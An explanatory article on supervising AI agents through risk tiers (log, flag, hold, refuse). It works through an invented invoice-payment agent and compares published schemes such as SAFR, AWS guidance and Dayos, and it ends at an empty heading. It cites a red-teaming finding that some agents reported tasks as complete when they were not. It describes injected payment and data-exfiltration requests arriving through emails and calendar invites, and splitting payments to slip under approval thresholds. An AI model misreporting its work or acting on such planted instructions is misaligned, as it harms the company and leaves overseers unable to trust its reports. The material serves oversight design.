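# Risk-tiered oversight and runtime views for supervising AI agents

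## Agents, supervisors and the limits of approving every step

Risk-tiered oversight is a way of supervising AI agents in which a company sorts its agents' possible actions into oversight tiers by the harm they could cause. The system runs some actions and only logs them, runs others and sends them to a person to check later, holds others until a person approves them, and refuses the rest. The supervisor follows the agents on a runtime view, a display that shows what they are doing while there is still time to stop or correct them.

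*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that act independently towards complex goals under limited human oversight. An agent can send an email or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody uses it. One instruction to an agent can set off dozens of such steps. Somebody has to decide which steps a person should check, and the two simplest approaches, checking every step beforehand or checking every step afterwards, both fail.

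### One invoice, seven actions

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. An email arrives with a £4,200 invoice from a packaging supplier. The agent (1) opens the email and its attachment, (2) looks up the supplier's record and (3) looks up the purchase order, which shows the same amount. The invoice lists a different bank account from the one on record, so the agent (4) changes the record to match. It then (5) drafts a reply confirming receipt, (6) pays £4,200 into the new account and (7) marks the invoice as settled.

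Each numbered step is an action, meaning one call to a software tool that has an effect or returns a result. A tool is a function that another program offers the agent, such as "make payment", which takes an amount and an account. The whole sequence from email to settled invoice is a run. A permission is the right to use a tool, often within limits. For instance, this agent may read any supplier record but may pay out no more than £5,000 at a time.

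The language model inside an agent only proposes a call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system of four parts: the model, the software around it (the harness), the environment in which calls take effect, and the person or institution that delegates the task. The harness can pass a proposed call on or stop it, and the bank or the accounts system then applies its own checks. A supervisor's rules can therefore operate between the proposal and its effect. Correct form is little evidence that a call is safe, though. The payment in step six is well formed and under its limit, but it may still have gone to a thief who wrote the email.

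### Before, during and after the run

The theory of this kind of work predates language models and developed around aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists the supervisor's tasks: plan, teach the machine through commands, monitor the execution, discover when it fails or finishes, intervene (in an emergency, to take manual control or to reprogram), and learn from experience.

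For the invoice agent, planning and teaching come before the run, when the company writes instructions, grants permissions and perhaps approves a plan. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) collects examples of products that show the agent's plan and let the user edit it before the agent acts. Permissions are stronger than instructions because an agent without permission to change bank details cannot change them, while an instruction never to change them without a phone call works only if the agent follows it. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set boundaries in advance and still thought they had little control. One complained that the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent.

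While an agent is running, a person can watch it, approve or refuse individual actions, or stop it. Afterwards, they can review the result, repair any damage and change the instructions for next time.

Software developers, who have used capable agents for longer than most accounts departments have, supervise them somewhat differently from Sheridan's scheme. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents for about 40 minutes each and had them draw how they supervised the agents. Teaching had largely disappeared as a separate first step because the written plan served as the instruction. Reviewing finished work, which Sheridan had counted as part of monitoring, had become a separate stage. The developers also added a waiting stage, which his framework lacks, when they left the agent alone and turned to another task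 or YouTube.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually sort these arrangements with three phrases. A human *in* the loop takes part in each decision, a human *on* the loop watches and can step in, and a human *out of* the loop does neither. These phrases are useful but imprecise, and a vendor who promises a human in the loop could mean several things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate fields. The human's role is to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in the debate on autonomous weapons, and to supply feedback for training in machine learning.

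*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes classifying a person's oversight role by what would happen without her. If the process could produce no output, she is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would produce its output anyway but she can prevent, change or override it, she is on the loop and works as a switch. A small design choice determines which role she has. A clerk is a gate if a payment waits for her approval, but a switch if it goes out after ten minutes unless she vetoes it. In the second case, the payment goes out even if she is away.

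This is a real improvement, but each phrase still leaves something open:

- **In the loop** does not settle *which* process the person belongs to, or whether she is thinking. Baum and Laux give the case of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its route alone. Likewise the clerk may be a gate for payments and have nothing to do with drafts. A mandatory sign-off also counts as a gate however routine it has become.
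- **On the loop** leaves the timing open. Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous oversight (watching live, able to stop this action), asynchronous oversight (reading logs later, able to change only future ones) and anticipatory oversight (setting the limits beforehand). The clock is not what separates the first two. If payments sit in a batch until five o'clock and the clerk checks the batch before release, her oversight is synchronous, only slow.
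- **Out of the loop** may describe an agent that nobody can stop in time, even though somebody chose its limits and can tighten them tomorrow. In research on automation the phrase also describes a state of mind, that of an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing. A person can formally be a gate and be out of the loop in this second sense.

It is safer to state, for each kind of action, who can stop it and until when.

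### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer, whether a person or a program, can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks. Both rates depend on the reviewer, while the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, depends on the agent and its surroundings.

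Suppose the company receives 300 invoices a day. At seven actions each, that makes 2,100 actions a day and a little over 10,000 in a working week. The counts below are invented figures for one reviewer and 10,000 actions.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer blocks | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Reviewer lets through | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is 199 out of 9,950, or 2%, and the base rate is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. Only 40 of the 239 blocked actions, about one in six, were harmful, because harmless actions were so common that blocking just 2% of them produced 199 false alarms. If the agent improves until only 5 actions in 10,000 are harmful, and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, the share of blocked actions that are harmful falls to about one in fifty.

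The share of correct decisions is a poor measure here. The reviewer in the table decides correctly 97.9% of the time, while someone who approves everything without reading it scores 99.5%, despite a miss rate of 100%.

### Why approving everything fails

If the clerk spends thirty seconds on each of the 2,100 daily actions, she needs seventeen and a half hours a day. Thirty seconds is also far too short for the one check that would expose the false bank account, which is to call the supplier on a number the company already had. Hiring a second and third clerk would provide the hours but use up the savings that the agent was supposed to bring. Zhu and Cai remark that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegation.

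Speed makes this worse. An agent that doesn't wait for approval produces steps faster than the clerk can read them, but making it wait seven times per invoice slows it to her pace.

Approving every step also wears down the clerk's attention. At the base rate in the table, only one action in 200 is harmful, and most of the others are look-ups that could do little damage. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people have to approve so many prompts that they stop looking closely at them. They connect it with what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a system does more by itself, its operator loses skill and grasp of the situation, so she is least ready when she is needed most. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence comes from chatbots and coding tools rather than payment desks. But the argument about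 rarity does not depend on any particular experiment, because a clerk who has been right to approve 199 actions has been encouraged to approve the next one too.

Even a tireless clerk could miss some harm, because she would judge actions one at a time. Zhu and Cai note that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to a result that nobody permitted. For example, changing a bank account and paying a £4,200 invoice that matches its purchase order are both ordinary actions, but together they can amount to fraud. An approval request that shows only the payment gives the clerk no reason to refuse it.

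### Why reviewing only afterwards fails

The opposite policy is to let the agent work and read the log at the end of the week. This is sensible for much of the invoice run, because a bad draft harms nobody until someone sends it, and the clerk can reopen an invoice that the agent wrongly marked as settled. The policy suits coding agents even better, since developers can inspect the changes, run tests and often revert what failed. That may be why the developers in Park and colleagues' study could leave their agents unattended.

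Money sent to a thief may be impossible to recover. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback needs a safe state to return to, and that irreversible actions may leave none. They also doubt emergency stops, because somebody must have foreseen the event that triggers the stop. Delay also makes some errors worse. The false account that entered the supplier's record on Tuesday will receive every later payment to that supplier until someone corrects the record, so by Friday the company may have lost the value of several invoices.

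Another weakness of late review is that the agent's own account of its work may be wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a red-teaming study of live agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system showed that it was not. A reviewer on Friday therefore needs the bank statement and the change history of the supplier's record, because the agent's summary is not enough.

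### Moving control to the two ends of the run

Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group leader whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she defeats the purpose of having the agent. If she looks only at periodic totals, she sees too little detail. The agent has a decent reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic, but over a week it disproportionately turns away students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would object to that pattern at once, but she couldn't see it in any single refusal.

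They therefore argue that the main work of supervision has to happen before the agent acts, in what Sheridan calls planning and teaching, and afterwards, in what he calls learning. Beforehand, the supervisor writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh where the rules run out, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. For the invoice agent, these might read: pay valid invoices by their due date; never pay more than £5,000; query a small supplier's faulty invoice before rejecting it; stop if the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on record. Afterwards, she reads what the agent did across many runs, finds what she failed to write down, and revises the agenda.

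This argument is philosophical and has not been tested in a working deployment, but developers' reports fit it fairly well. Park and colleagues also sorted 1,114 passages from Reddit discussions of coding agents by stage of supervision. Of these, 366 concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. A language model had preselected the threads, and people post about what bothers them, so the counts are weak evidence of how much time developers spend on each stage. The passages also come from software development, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo.

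The premise that intervention defeats the purpose of an agent seems stronger than it needs to be, since it applies only when a person intervenes on every action. If the company holds only two of the seven actions, the change of bank details and the payment, the other five run at full speed. Baum and colleagues leave room for this, since their triggers call a person in during the run and they present advance control as a complement to live intervention. The practical dispute is then about which actions should trigger a hold and how many holds a person can take seriously.

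They also raise an objection to their own proposal: written limits and regular inspections can create an illusion of control, where the paperwork is in order but the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A rule about bank accounts does nothing unless the harness enforces it or the agent reliably follows it. The supervisor's work also shifts to reading the runs and keeping the rules current, and a supervisor without support will stop doing it.

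### Checking the supervisor

The supervisor also makes decisions when she sets the £5,000 limit, lets look-ups run freely, and approves or refuses the new bank account on Tuesday. A decision or tier assignment is *reviewable* if its record lets another person reconstruct, question and change it.

A log line with the clerk's name and the word "approved" falls short of this. To reconstruct her decision, a colleague needs to know what the approval request showed her, which rule held the action, what she did to check it and what reason she gave. If she approved it because she had rung the supplier, the colleague can confirm the call. If the request showed the amount but not the change of account, the fault lies largely with the display, and blaming the clerk would leave the same problem for the next clerk. The supplier who never received its £4,200 also has an interest in knowing why the payment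 was approved. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

More recording is not always better. Baum and colleagues say that a million justifications that only machines can read would fail as a basis for inspection, even if each were correct. They also ask that revisions reach the running system reliably and in time. If the company decides on Wednesday that every change of bank details needs a phone call, but the harness applies the old rule until the end of the month, the company will keep making an error it has already documented.

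## Sorting an agent's actions into oversight tiers

Common sense is enough to pick out the two riskiest of the invoice agent's seven actions, changing bank details and making a payment. But once the agent has forty tools, or a clerk asks why a £30 payment has to wait for her approval while an email to a stranger is sent without it, the company needs a procedure it can repeat and defend: listing the actions the agent can take, rating each one, assigning it a tier and writing down why.

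### Listing the actions

The list should cover everything the agent can do, including actions nobody expects it to take. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, calls this range the action-space and says that the agent's tools and its permissions on them determine it. The list should therefore come from the tool definitions and credentials, because the agent's instructions describe only the intended work. For example, the accounts software might offer "delete supplier" as well as "update supplier", even though processing an invoice never requires deleting a supplier.

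If the task doesn't need an action, the company should remove the tool or permission that allows it, because an action the agent cannot take needs no tier or reviewer.

A list of tool names is too coarse for sorting actions into tiers. "Send email" covers both sending a receipt to a known supplier and sending the whole supplier database to a stranger, so each entry should give the object of the action, its destination and, for payments, the amount. This approach doesn't work for an agent that operates a computer through its screen and mouse, because the agent can do whatever a person at the keyboard could. The company then has to restrict which sites and applications the agent can open, and rate those.

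The list also goes out of date even if the agent's code stays the same. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how systems decide what an agent may do. They point out that an agent's reach grows whenever somebody connects a new tool or a tool's provider changes its description, and they call for new approval each time.

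### Rating each action

IMDA separates impact (how bad the result would be) from likelihood (how probable a bad result is). Size of harm, reversibility, reach outside the organisation and sensitivity of data mainly affect impact. A company can rate these factors before it first runs the agent.

The useful measure of harm is the worst result that could plausibly follow from a single action of that type. A payment ranks above a look-up because a wrong payment can lose the whole sum, while a wrong look-up wastes a minute.

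Restoring a record does not undo what happened while it was wrong, so reversibility is easy to overrate. The clerk can restore the old bank account in ten seconds, but that does not recover the money that went to the false one. IMDA adds that some changes are hard to reverse because they create obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Engineers can sometimes improve an action's reversibility rating. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) mention a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse each group as a unit.

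An action that reaches outside the organisation is harder to reverse, since the organisation controls its own database but not a supplier's inbox. Outside contact also makes harm more likely, because an agent that reads material from strangers may read malicious instructions planted in it. IMDA's scheme counts access to external systems towards both the severity and the likelihood of harm. The rating should also go up for personal or confidential data, and up again if the agent has a lasting memory that could carry the data into another task.

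Novelty and authorisation mostly affect likelihood, and the company can rate them fully only when the agent proposes the action. A payment is novel if the account is new, the amount is unusual for that supplier or it is the fortieth payment in an hour. Surapani and colleagues propose a risk score that takes into account departures from the usual order, volume, destination or arguments of an agent's calls.

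Rating authorisation requires tracing who asked for the action. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a second agent that handles finance, and the payment goes through on a valid credential. The payment service can identify the program that called it, but not the email where the request originated. In a companion example, a calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The system refuses because the user delegated only the reading of a calendar and because the request came from untrusted text, so it doesn't have to recognise the text as malicious. For the invoice agent, the company's standing instruction covers paying valid invoices, but nobody at the company asked for the new bank account, so that change should get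 the worst rating for authorisation.

### Choosing one of four tiers

With the ratings in hand, the company can ask four questions about each action and stop at the first yes.

1. Is this something the company would never want the agent to do? Refuse it.
2. Could one such action do serious harm that nobody could repair afterwards? Hold it for approval.
3. Could it do harm that somebody could repair if they found it in time? Run it and flag it for later review.
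4. Is any remaining harm too small to be worth a person's routine attention? Run it and log it.

An action's worst rating should determine its oversight tier. A change of bank details stays inside the company, looks ordinary and takes seconds to reverse in the database, so an average score would make it a medium risk and hide the fact that it determines where the next payment goes. Surapani and colleagues make the related point that an automated risk score may be used to decide whether a permitted action needs extra approval, but must not override a flat prohibition.

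The clerk can release a held payment from her approval screen, but if the system refuses a payment, anyone who still wants it made has to make it themselves through the company's ordinary process, including any second signature it requires. The tier for later review needs a deadline. If the bank can recall a payment only until midnight, a review on Friday is useful for finding patterns but comes too late to recall the payment.

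The last step is to record the reason in two or three sentences that somebody could disagree with. A note might read, "Hold any change to a supplier's bank details. A false account diverts every later payment, and the bank may not recover the money. The approver must ring the supplier on a number already on record. Head of accounts, 7 October 2026." A colleague who thinks this is too strict can then see which claim to dispute. Without such a note, the boundary exists only as a software setting, which Surapani and colleagues warn against when they ask for it to be explicit and auditable.

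### Published schemes

The closest published match to these four tiers is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a finance white paper. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, wrote it with industry and published it on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names eight partners, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa.

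SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, each proposed action comes with a structured record of the agent's intent, reasons and evidence. The system first checks the agent against a registry, then fetches the relevant rules from a controls repository, which holds the institution's policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and the user's mandates. A "disposition engine" compares the action with those rules and returns one of four outcomes: auto-execute, which runs the action; observe, which runs it but flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore; escalate, which holds it; or deny, which refuses it. An append-only audit log keeps every decision. A bank can build the record-keeping into its agent or put a gateway in front of an existing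 one.

When the agent writes the record itself, the rules should rely as much as possible on facts the system can check independently, such as the amount and the date the account last changed.

SAFR has no legal force. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. MAS is preparing broader guidelines on AI risk, and PYMNTS reports that MAS told parliament on 5 August that these cover agents. SAFR also leaves the hardest choice to each institution, which must set its own rules for whether a £4,200 payment runs or waits. The published uses come from companies that helped develop the framework, or their subsidiaries, so they serve more as illustrations than as tests.

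*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services' guidance for people who build agents, has three tiers. If an action carries little risk and somebody can reverse it, the agent takes it alone ("autonomous"). At medium risk the agent still goes ahead, but the system informs the operator ("notify"). Anything high-risk or irreversible waits until a person approves it ("approve"). An automated filter, separate from the tiers, blocks actions that break policy before any reviewer sees them.

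Surapani and colleagues also propose three levels, which differ in who checks the agent's authority. For low-risk reads, the agent carries a narrow credential and the system logs what it does. For medium-risk operations, the server that owns the resource checks the request. External messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments go back to the person who delegated the task.

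In Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus companion report, on human oversight, Bengio and colleagues recommend human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. They set no number of tiers and leave deployers to combine approval, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. They also recommend relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries took part in the wider Consensus, which makes it good evidence of what experts recommend. It is weaker evidence that the recommendations prevent losses, since the illustrations for Principle 10 draw heavily on developers' own documents. One illustration is OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such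 as email, and declines some high-risk operations.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, replaced its own IT help desk software with an agent. Dayos scored every type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer and needs an engineer to approve its proposed fixes for another 30%. It does not work on the remaining 10%.

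| Scheme | Runs freely | Runs under a check | Waits for a person | Agent may not do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFR | Auto-execute | Observe | Escalate | Deny |
| AWS | Low-risk, reversible actions | Medium-risk actions, with the operator aware | High-risk or irreversible actions | No tier, but a filter blocks policy violations |
| Surapani and colleagues | Low-risk reads | Medium-risk operations, which a server checks | Payments, external messages, deletions, permission changes, deployments | No tier, but flat prohibitions apply |
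| Operator, in Bengio and colleagues | Remaining actions | Work on sensitive sites, with the user watching | Actions with real-world consequences | Some high-risk operations |
| Dayos, in IMDA | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries, with biweekly audits of a sample | None | Accounts updates, connection fixes | Production deployments, security changes |

The most useful difference between the schemes is in how they handle payments. Surapani and colleagues require a person to approve every payment. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere describes an arrangement in which only payments above a set amount wait for it. SAFR's published uses include agents that execute routine transactions on their own within a predefined mandate. Approving every payment has much of the same problem as approving every action. At a company with 300 invoices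 a day, the payments alone would take a clerk seven and a half hours at ninety seconds each. A mandate with limits is more workable, but approving every payment still makes sense in the first weeks, when the company doesn't know how often the agent gets a payment wrong.

"Medium risk" means something different in almost every scheme. AWS lets the action run and notifies an operator, Surapani and colleagues have a server check it, and Dayos makes it wait for an engineer. Two companies could therefore both report a middle tier for medium-risk actions when only one has a person who can stop those actions.

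AWS also sends an action to a person if it is high-risk *or* irreversible. Read literally, this rule would hold for review every email that confirms receipt of an invoice, because nobody can unsend it. Asking about harm first avoids this, because an irreversible action that is only a nuisance can run without review, and a person can apologise for it later.

The schemes also differ on whether a person's approval should be enough to permit any action. Dayos says it should not be for production deployments, and SAFR and Operator both include refusal as an outcome. In AWS's tiers and those of Surapani and colleagues, the top level is approval. A separate refusal tier seems worth having because a tired reviewer can't approve the actions in it.

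The Dayos table also shows how hard the categories are to apply. It treats access requests as low in severity and fully reversible, yet it bars the agent from "permission modifications", and granting someone access seems to modify a permission. Withdrawing access later does not undo any copying the person has already done. The employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposed solution, which guards against misunderstandings but not against a dishonest employee.

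### The invoice agent's tiers

The table below applies the four questions to the invoice agent. An account is "established" if it has been unchanged on the supplier's record for at least 30 days. The thresholds are invented.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Leaves the company? | Sensitive data? | New or unclear request? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email, supplier record or purchase order | Low | Nothing to undo | No | Some | No | Run and log |
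| Draft a reply | Low | Yes | No | Some | No | Run and log |
| Mark an invoice as settled | Low | Yes | No | No | No | Run and log |
| Confirm receipt to the address on record | Low | No | Yes | No | No | Run and flag |
| Email a company file, or write to a new address | High | No | Yes | Often | Yes | Hold |
| Change a supplier's phone number | High | Partly | No | Some | Yes | Hold |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Hold |
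| Pay up to £500 to an established account | Low | Usually | Yes | Some | No | Run and flag |
| Pay over £500 and up to £5,000 to an established account | High | Sometimes | Yes | Some | No | Hold |
| Pay up to £5,000 to a new or recently changed account | High | Rarely | Yes | Some | Yes | Hold |
| Pay more than £5,000 | Very high | Sometimes | Yes | Some | Varies | Refuse |
| Raise its own payment limit | Very high | Partly | No | No | Yes | Refuse |

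The phone number is the row most likely to surprise an accounts department, because changing a contact number looks like clerical work. The clerk calls that number to confirm a supplier's new bank account, so a thief who gets the number changed before the account will answer the call himself. An action can need a high rating because another control depends on it, and the company will miss this if it rates each row in isolation.

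The agent can make small payments to established accounts without approval because the most common mistake is probably paying the same invoice twice, and a genuine supplier will usually refund or credit the overpayment. A new account could belong to a thief, who wouldn't return the money, so even a £50 payment to one waits for approval. If the agent is refused a £6,000 payment, a person pays the supplier instead.

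Reading stays in the lowest tier despite some risk. Opening an email does no damage in itself, but it is how a stranger's instructions reach the agent. The agent can't do its job without reading, so the protection has to come from the tiers assigned to the actions that might follow.

### Amounts, destinations and totals

The "make payment" tool appears in three tiers of the table, depending on the amount, the account and the account's recent history. Surapani and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent may charge the user's card for an $847 ticket to Tokyo because the user's delegation covers a flight there next Tuesday for up to $1,500. The same call for the same amount would fall outside the delegation if the ticket were to Osaka. A rule or automated reviewer that enforces the tiers therefore has to see these details as well as the tool's name.

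Splitting a large action into smaller ones can evade a threshold that applies to each action separately. A fraudulent £4,200 invoice needs approval, but nine invoices of about £467 each to an established account do not. If 180 of the day's 300 invoices fall under the threshold, up to £90,000 can leave the company that day without approval. Even without fraud, an agent that misreads one rule may make the same mistake on all 180.

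The company also needs limits on total payments. It might allow £1,000 of unapproved payments per supplier per week and £45,000 per day across all suppliers. The third of the nine split payments would then cross the supplier's limit and wait for the clerk. Crossing a limit should move the next payment into the hold tier and leave everything else running. The totals must cover all runs and all agents that draw on the same money, because each run handles a single invoice and will never come near the limit by itself.

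Limits on totals work well for money because amounts add up, but information doesn't add up so neatly. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that is allowed to read a calendar, locations, emails and contacts, and combines them to infer a relationship that none of them discloses. They assessed whether ten families of security mechanisms could limit this kind of accumulation according to the task's purpose, and found that none offered more than partial coverage. Their ratings apply only to the literature they reviewed. A company can still cap the number of supplier records that the agent reads in an hour, which would catch an attempt to copy the whole database but not a revealing combination of three records.

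Some combinations of actions are dangerous because of their order rather than their total, such as a change of bank details followed by a payment. The table covers this case by making a payment's tier depend on the date of the last change to the account. Rules like this only cover combinations that somebody anticipated.

### When holding an action pays

The ratings are based on a comparison that the company can write as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that an action of a given kind is harmful, *L* the loss the company avoids by stopping a harmful one in time, and *c* the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay. Let *d* be the reviewer's detection rate, the share of harmful actions she stops, which equals one minus the miss rate.

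Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With review, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The difference is what the review is worth, and holding the action pays when that exceeds its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and stopping a harmful one saves $50,000. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $25 per action reviewed, while one who catches a tenth saves $5. If each review costs $8, the first reviewer is worth the cost, but the second loses $3 per action. Catching every harmful action would save an average of $50 per action, so a reviewer must catch 8 ÷ 50, or 16%, of them to break even.

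Two of the six ratings, novelty and unclear authorisation, raise *p* in the formula. Harm, reach and sensitive data raise *L*. Reversibility lowers *L*, because *L* includes only the loss that a later check could not recover. A draft email can therefore go unreviewed even if one draft in ten is poor.

The formula can also set a threshold. Suppose one payment in 500 to an established account is wrong, the clerk catches half of the wrong ones, and she spends ninety seconds checking each payment, which costs 50p at £20 an hour. If the company loses the whole amount of a wrong payment, holding a payment for her to check breaks even at 0.50 ÷ (0.002 × 0.5) = £500, which is the figure in the table. If she caught only a quarter of the wrong payments, the threshold would rise to £1,000, and fewer payments would be worth holding.

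### When reviewers catch little

At a detection rate of 10%, the formula shows that an $8 review costs more than it saves. But the formula compares only this review with no review, so the result doesn't justify letting the action run freely. If the company cancels the review, it still faces an expected loss of $50 per action.

The company can also pay for a better check, such as a phone call that costs $15 and catches 90% of harmful actions. Or it can narrow the agent's permission so that a single mistake costs at most $5,000, and leave anything larger to people. The table compares these options, assuming the same chance of harm for each.

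| Treatment of one action | Expected loss that remains | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run freely | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Hold, reviewer catches 10% | $45 | $8 | $53 |
| Hold, reviewer catches 50% | $25 | $8 | $33 |
| Hold, phone call catches 90% | $5 | $15 | $20 |
| Cap the loss at $5,000, no review | $5 | $0 | $5 |

Whether any of these options is worthwhile depends on how much the agent saves. If it saves $12 of labour per action, and people doing the same work would make no costly mistakes, only the narrower permission is profitable, and running freely loses $38 per action. If the agent saves $30, the phone call is profitable too, but running freely still loses money. A weak reviewer is therefore a reason to ask whether the agent should have the permission at all in its present form.

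Dayos's third criterion, the feasibility of human review, addresses the same problem qualitatively. Holding an action for review helps little if a person cannot realistically judge it. If the action is also dangerous, it belongs in the refused tier until somebody finds a better check, such as a rule or an automated reviewer.

Weak review can also do harm that the formula leaves out. Because a person has approved the payment, people who handle it later, such as the bank's staff or the company's auditors, may check it less carefully. If they do, review with a 10% detection rate might leave the company worse off than having no review and saying so.

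### Where the formula breaks down

The company will rarely know *p*. Serious harm is uncommon, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If one action in a thousand is harmful, there is about a 5% chance of seeing 3,000 in a row without harm. It is more practical to calculate the break-even value of *p* and judge whether the true value could plausibly be lower. With *d* = 0.5, *L* = $50,000 and *c* = $8, review is worth its cost unless harm is rarer than about one in 3,100 actions. Few accountants would assume harm is that rare for changes of bank details that arrive by email.

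*p* also changes when someone is trying to steal. A fraudster who learns that payments under £500 run without approval will send invoices for £480, and the past error rate of small payments is then a poor guide to the next one. Limits on total payments help because they apply regardless of what the fraudster knows. Random checks of small payments also help because the fraudster can't predict which ones will be checked.

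The expected-cost formula works less well for very large losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million has the same expected cost, $50, as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000. A company that takes thousands of such actions can absorb an occasional $50,000 loss, because these losses average out. It may not survive a single $50 million loss, and the probability of such a rare event is usually a guess. When a loss would close the business, injure somebody or fall on people who never agreed to the risk, it is better to set a ceiling first, by refusing the action or removing the permission, and use the formula only for risks below that ceiling.

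The formula also ignores harmless actions that a reviewer refuses by mistake. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate and *w* the cost of one wrongly refused action, such as a late fee or a supplier who stops delivering. The condition becomes:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *w*

With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a cost of $200 per wrong refusal, false alarms add about $4 to the cost of reviewing each action. That brings the full cost to $12, so a review worth $25 still pays. If a wrong refusal costs $1,000, false alarms add about $20, and the same review loses $3 per action. Because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones, a small rise in false alarms can cancel a large improvement in detection. A company that praises its clerk for every payment she blocks, without counting the ones she should have let through, will push her toward more false alarms.

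## Deciding at runtime whether a rule, a model or a person reviews

The invoice agent's tier table has no effect until software applies it to each call the agent proposes. Some rows are easy to automate, since a program can compare an amount with £500 or count the days since an account last changed. But a fixed rule can't judge whether a reply to one supplier gives away another supplier's prices, or whether the instruction "sort out last month's invoices" covers issuing a refund. Companies therefore combine fixed rules with a human reviewer and an automated reviewer, which is a model or program separate from the agent.

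### The order of the checks

Fixed rules come first because they take almost no computation and give the same result every time. A rule can refuse an action, send it to a person or let it run. Refusals should take priority, so that a rule carelessly written to allow all payments can't override one that forbids payments over £5,000. If no rule settles whether an action can run, the automated reviewer judges it, and a person decides the cases the reviewer can't. OpenAI uses all three kinds of rule when its staff use Codex, its coding agent. Codex may reach expected network destinations, may not reach unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

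Some actions should go to a person without a model reviewing them first. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a system that answers patients' questions after they leave hospital. Fixed clinical indicators of an emergency, such as chest pain or severe bleeding, send the patient straight to a clinician, regardless of how the language model interprets the message. An emailed request to change a supplier's bank details should also go straight to a person. A model could compare the email with the supplier's record, but it couldn't ring the supplier, so its approval would be worth little.

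For everything else, a model saves people's time by reviewing cases first. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes using several models in sequence, with cheap ones to sort cases, mid-priced ones to screen them, and the strongest to judge the ambiguous or risky ones. People review only the cases that are high-stakes or still unresolved. The paper warns against passing cases directly from a mid-priced model to people, because the model's false alarms would overwhelm them.

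The company must also decide whether the automated reviewer can loosen a tier or only tighten it. For the invoice agent, only tightening is safer. If a £320 invoice looks like a reworded copy of one paid last week, the reviewer can hold a payment that would otherwise have run. If it could also release held payments, a thief would only need to fool the model. Coding products do let the model approve actions that would otherwise have waited for the user.

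### Why the checkpoint sits outside the agent

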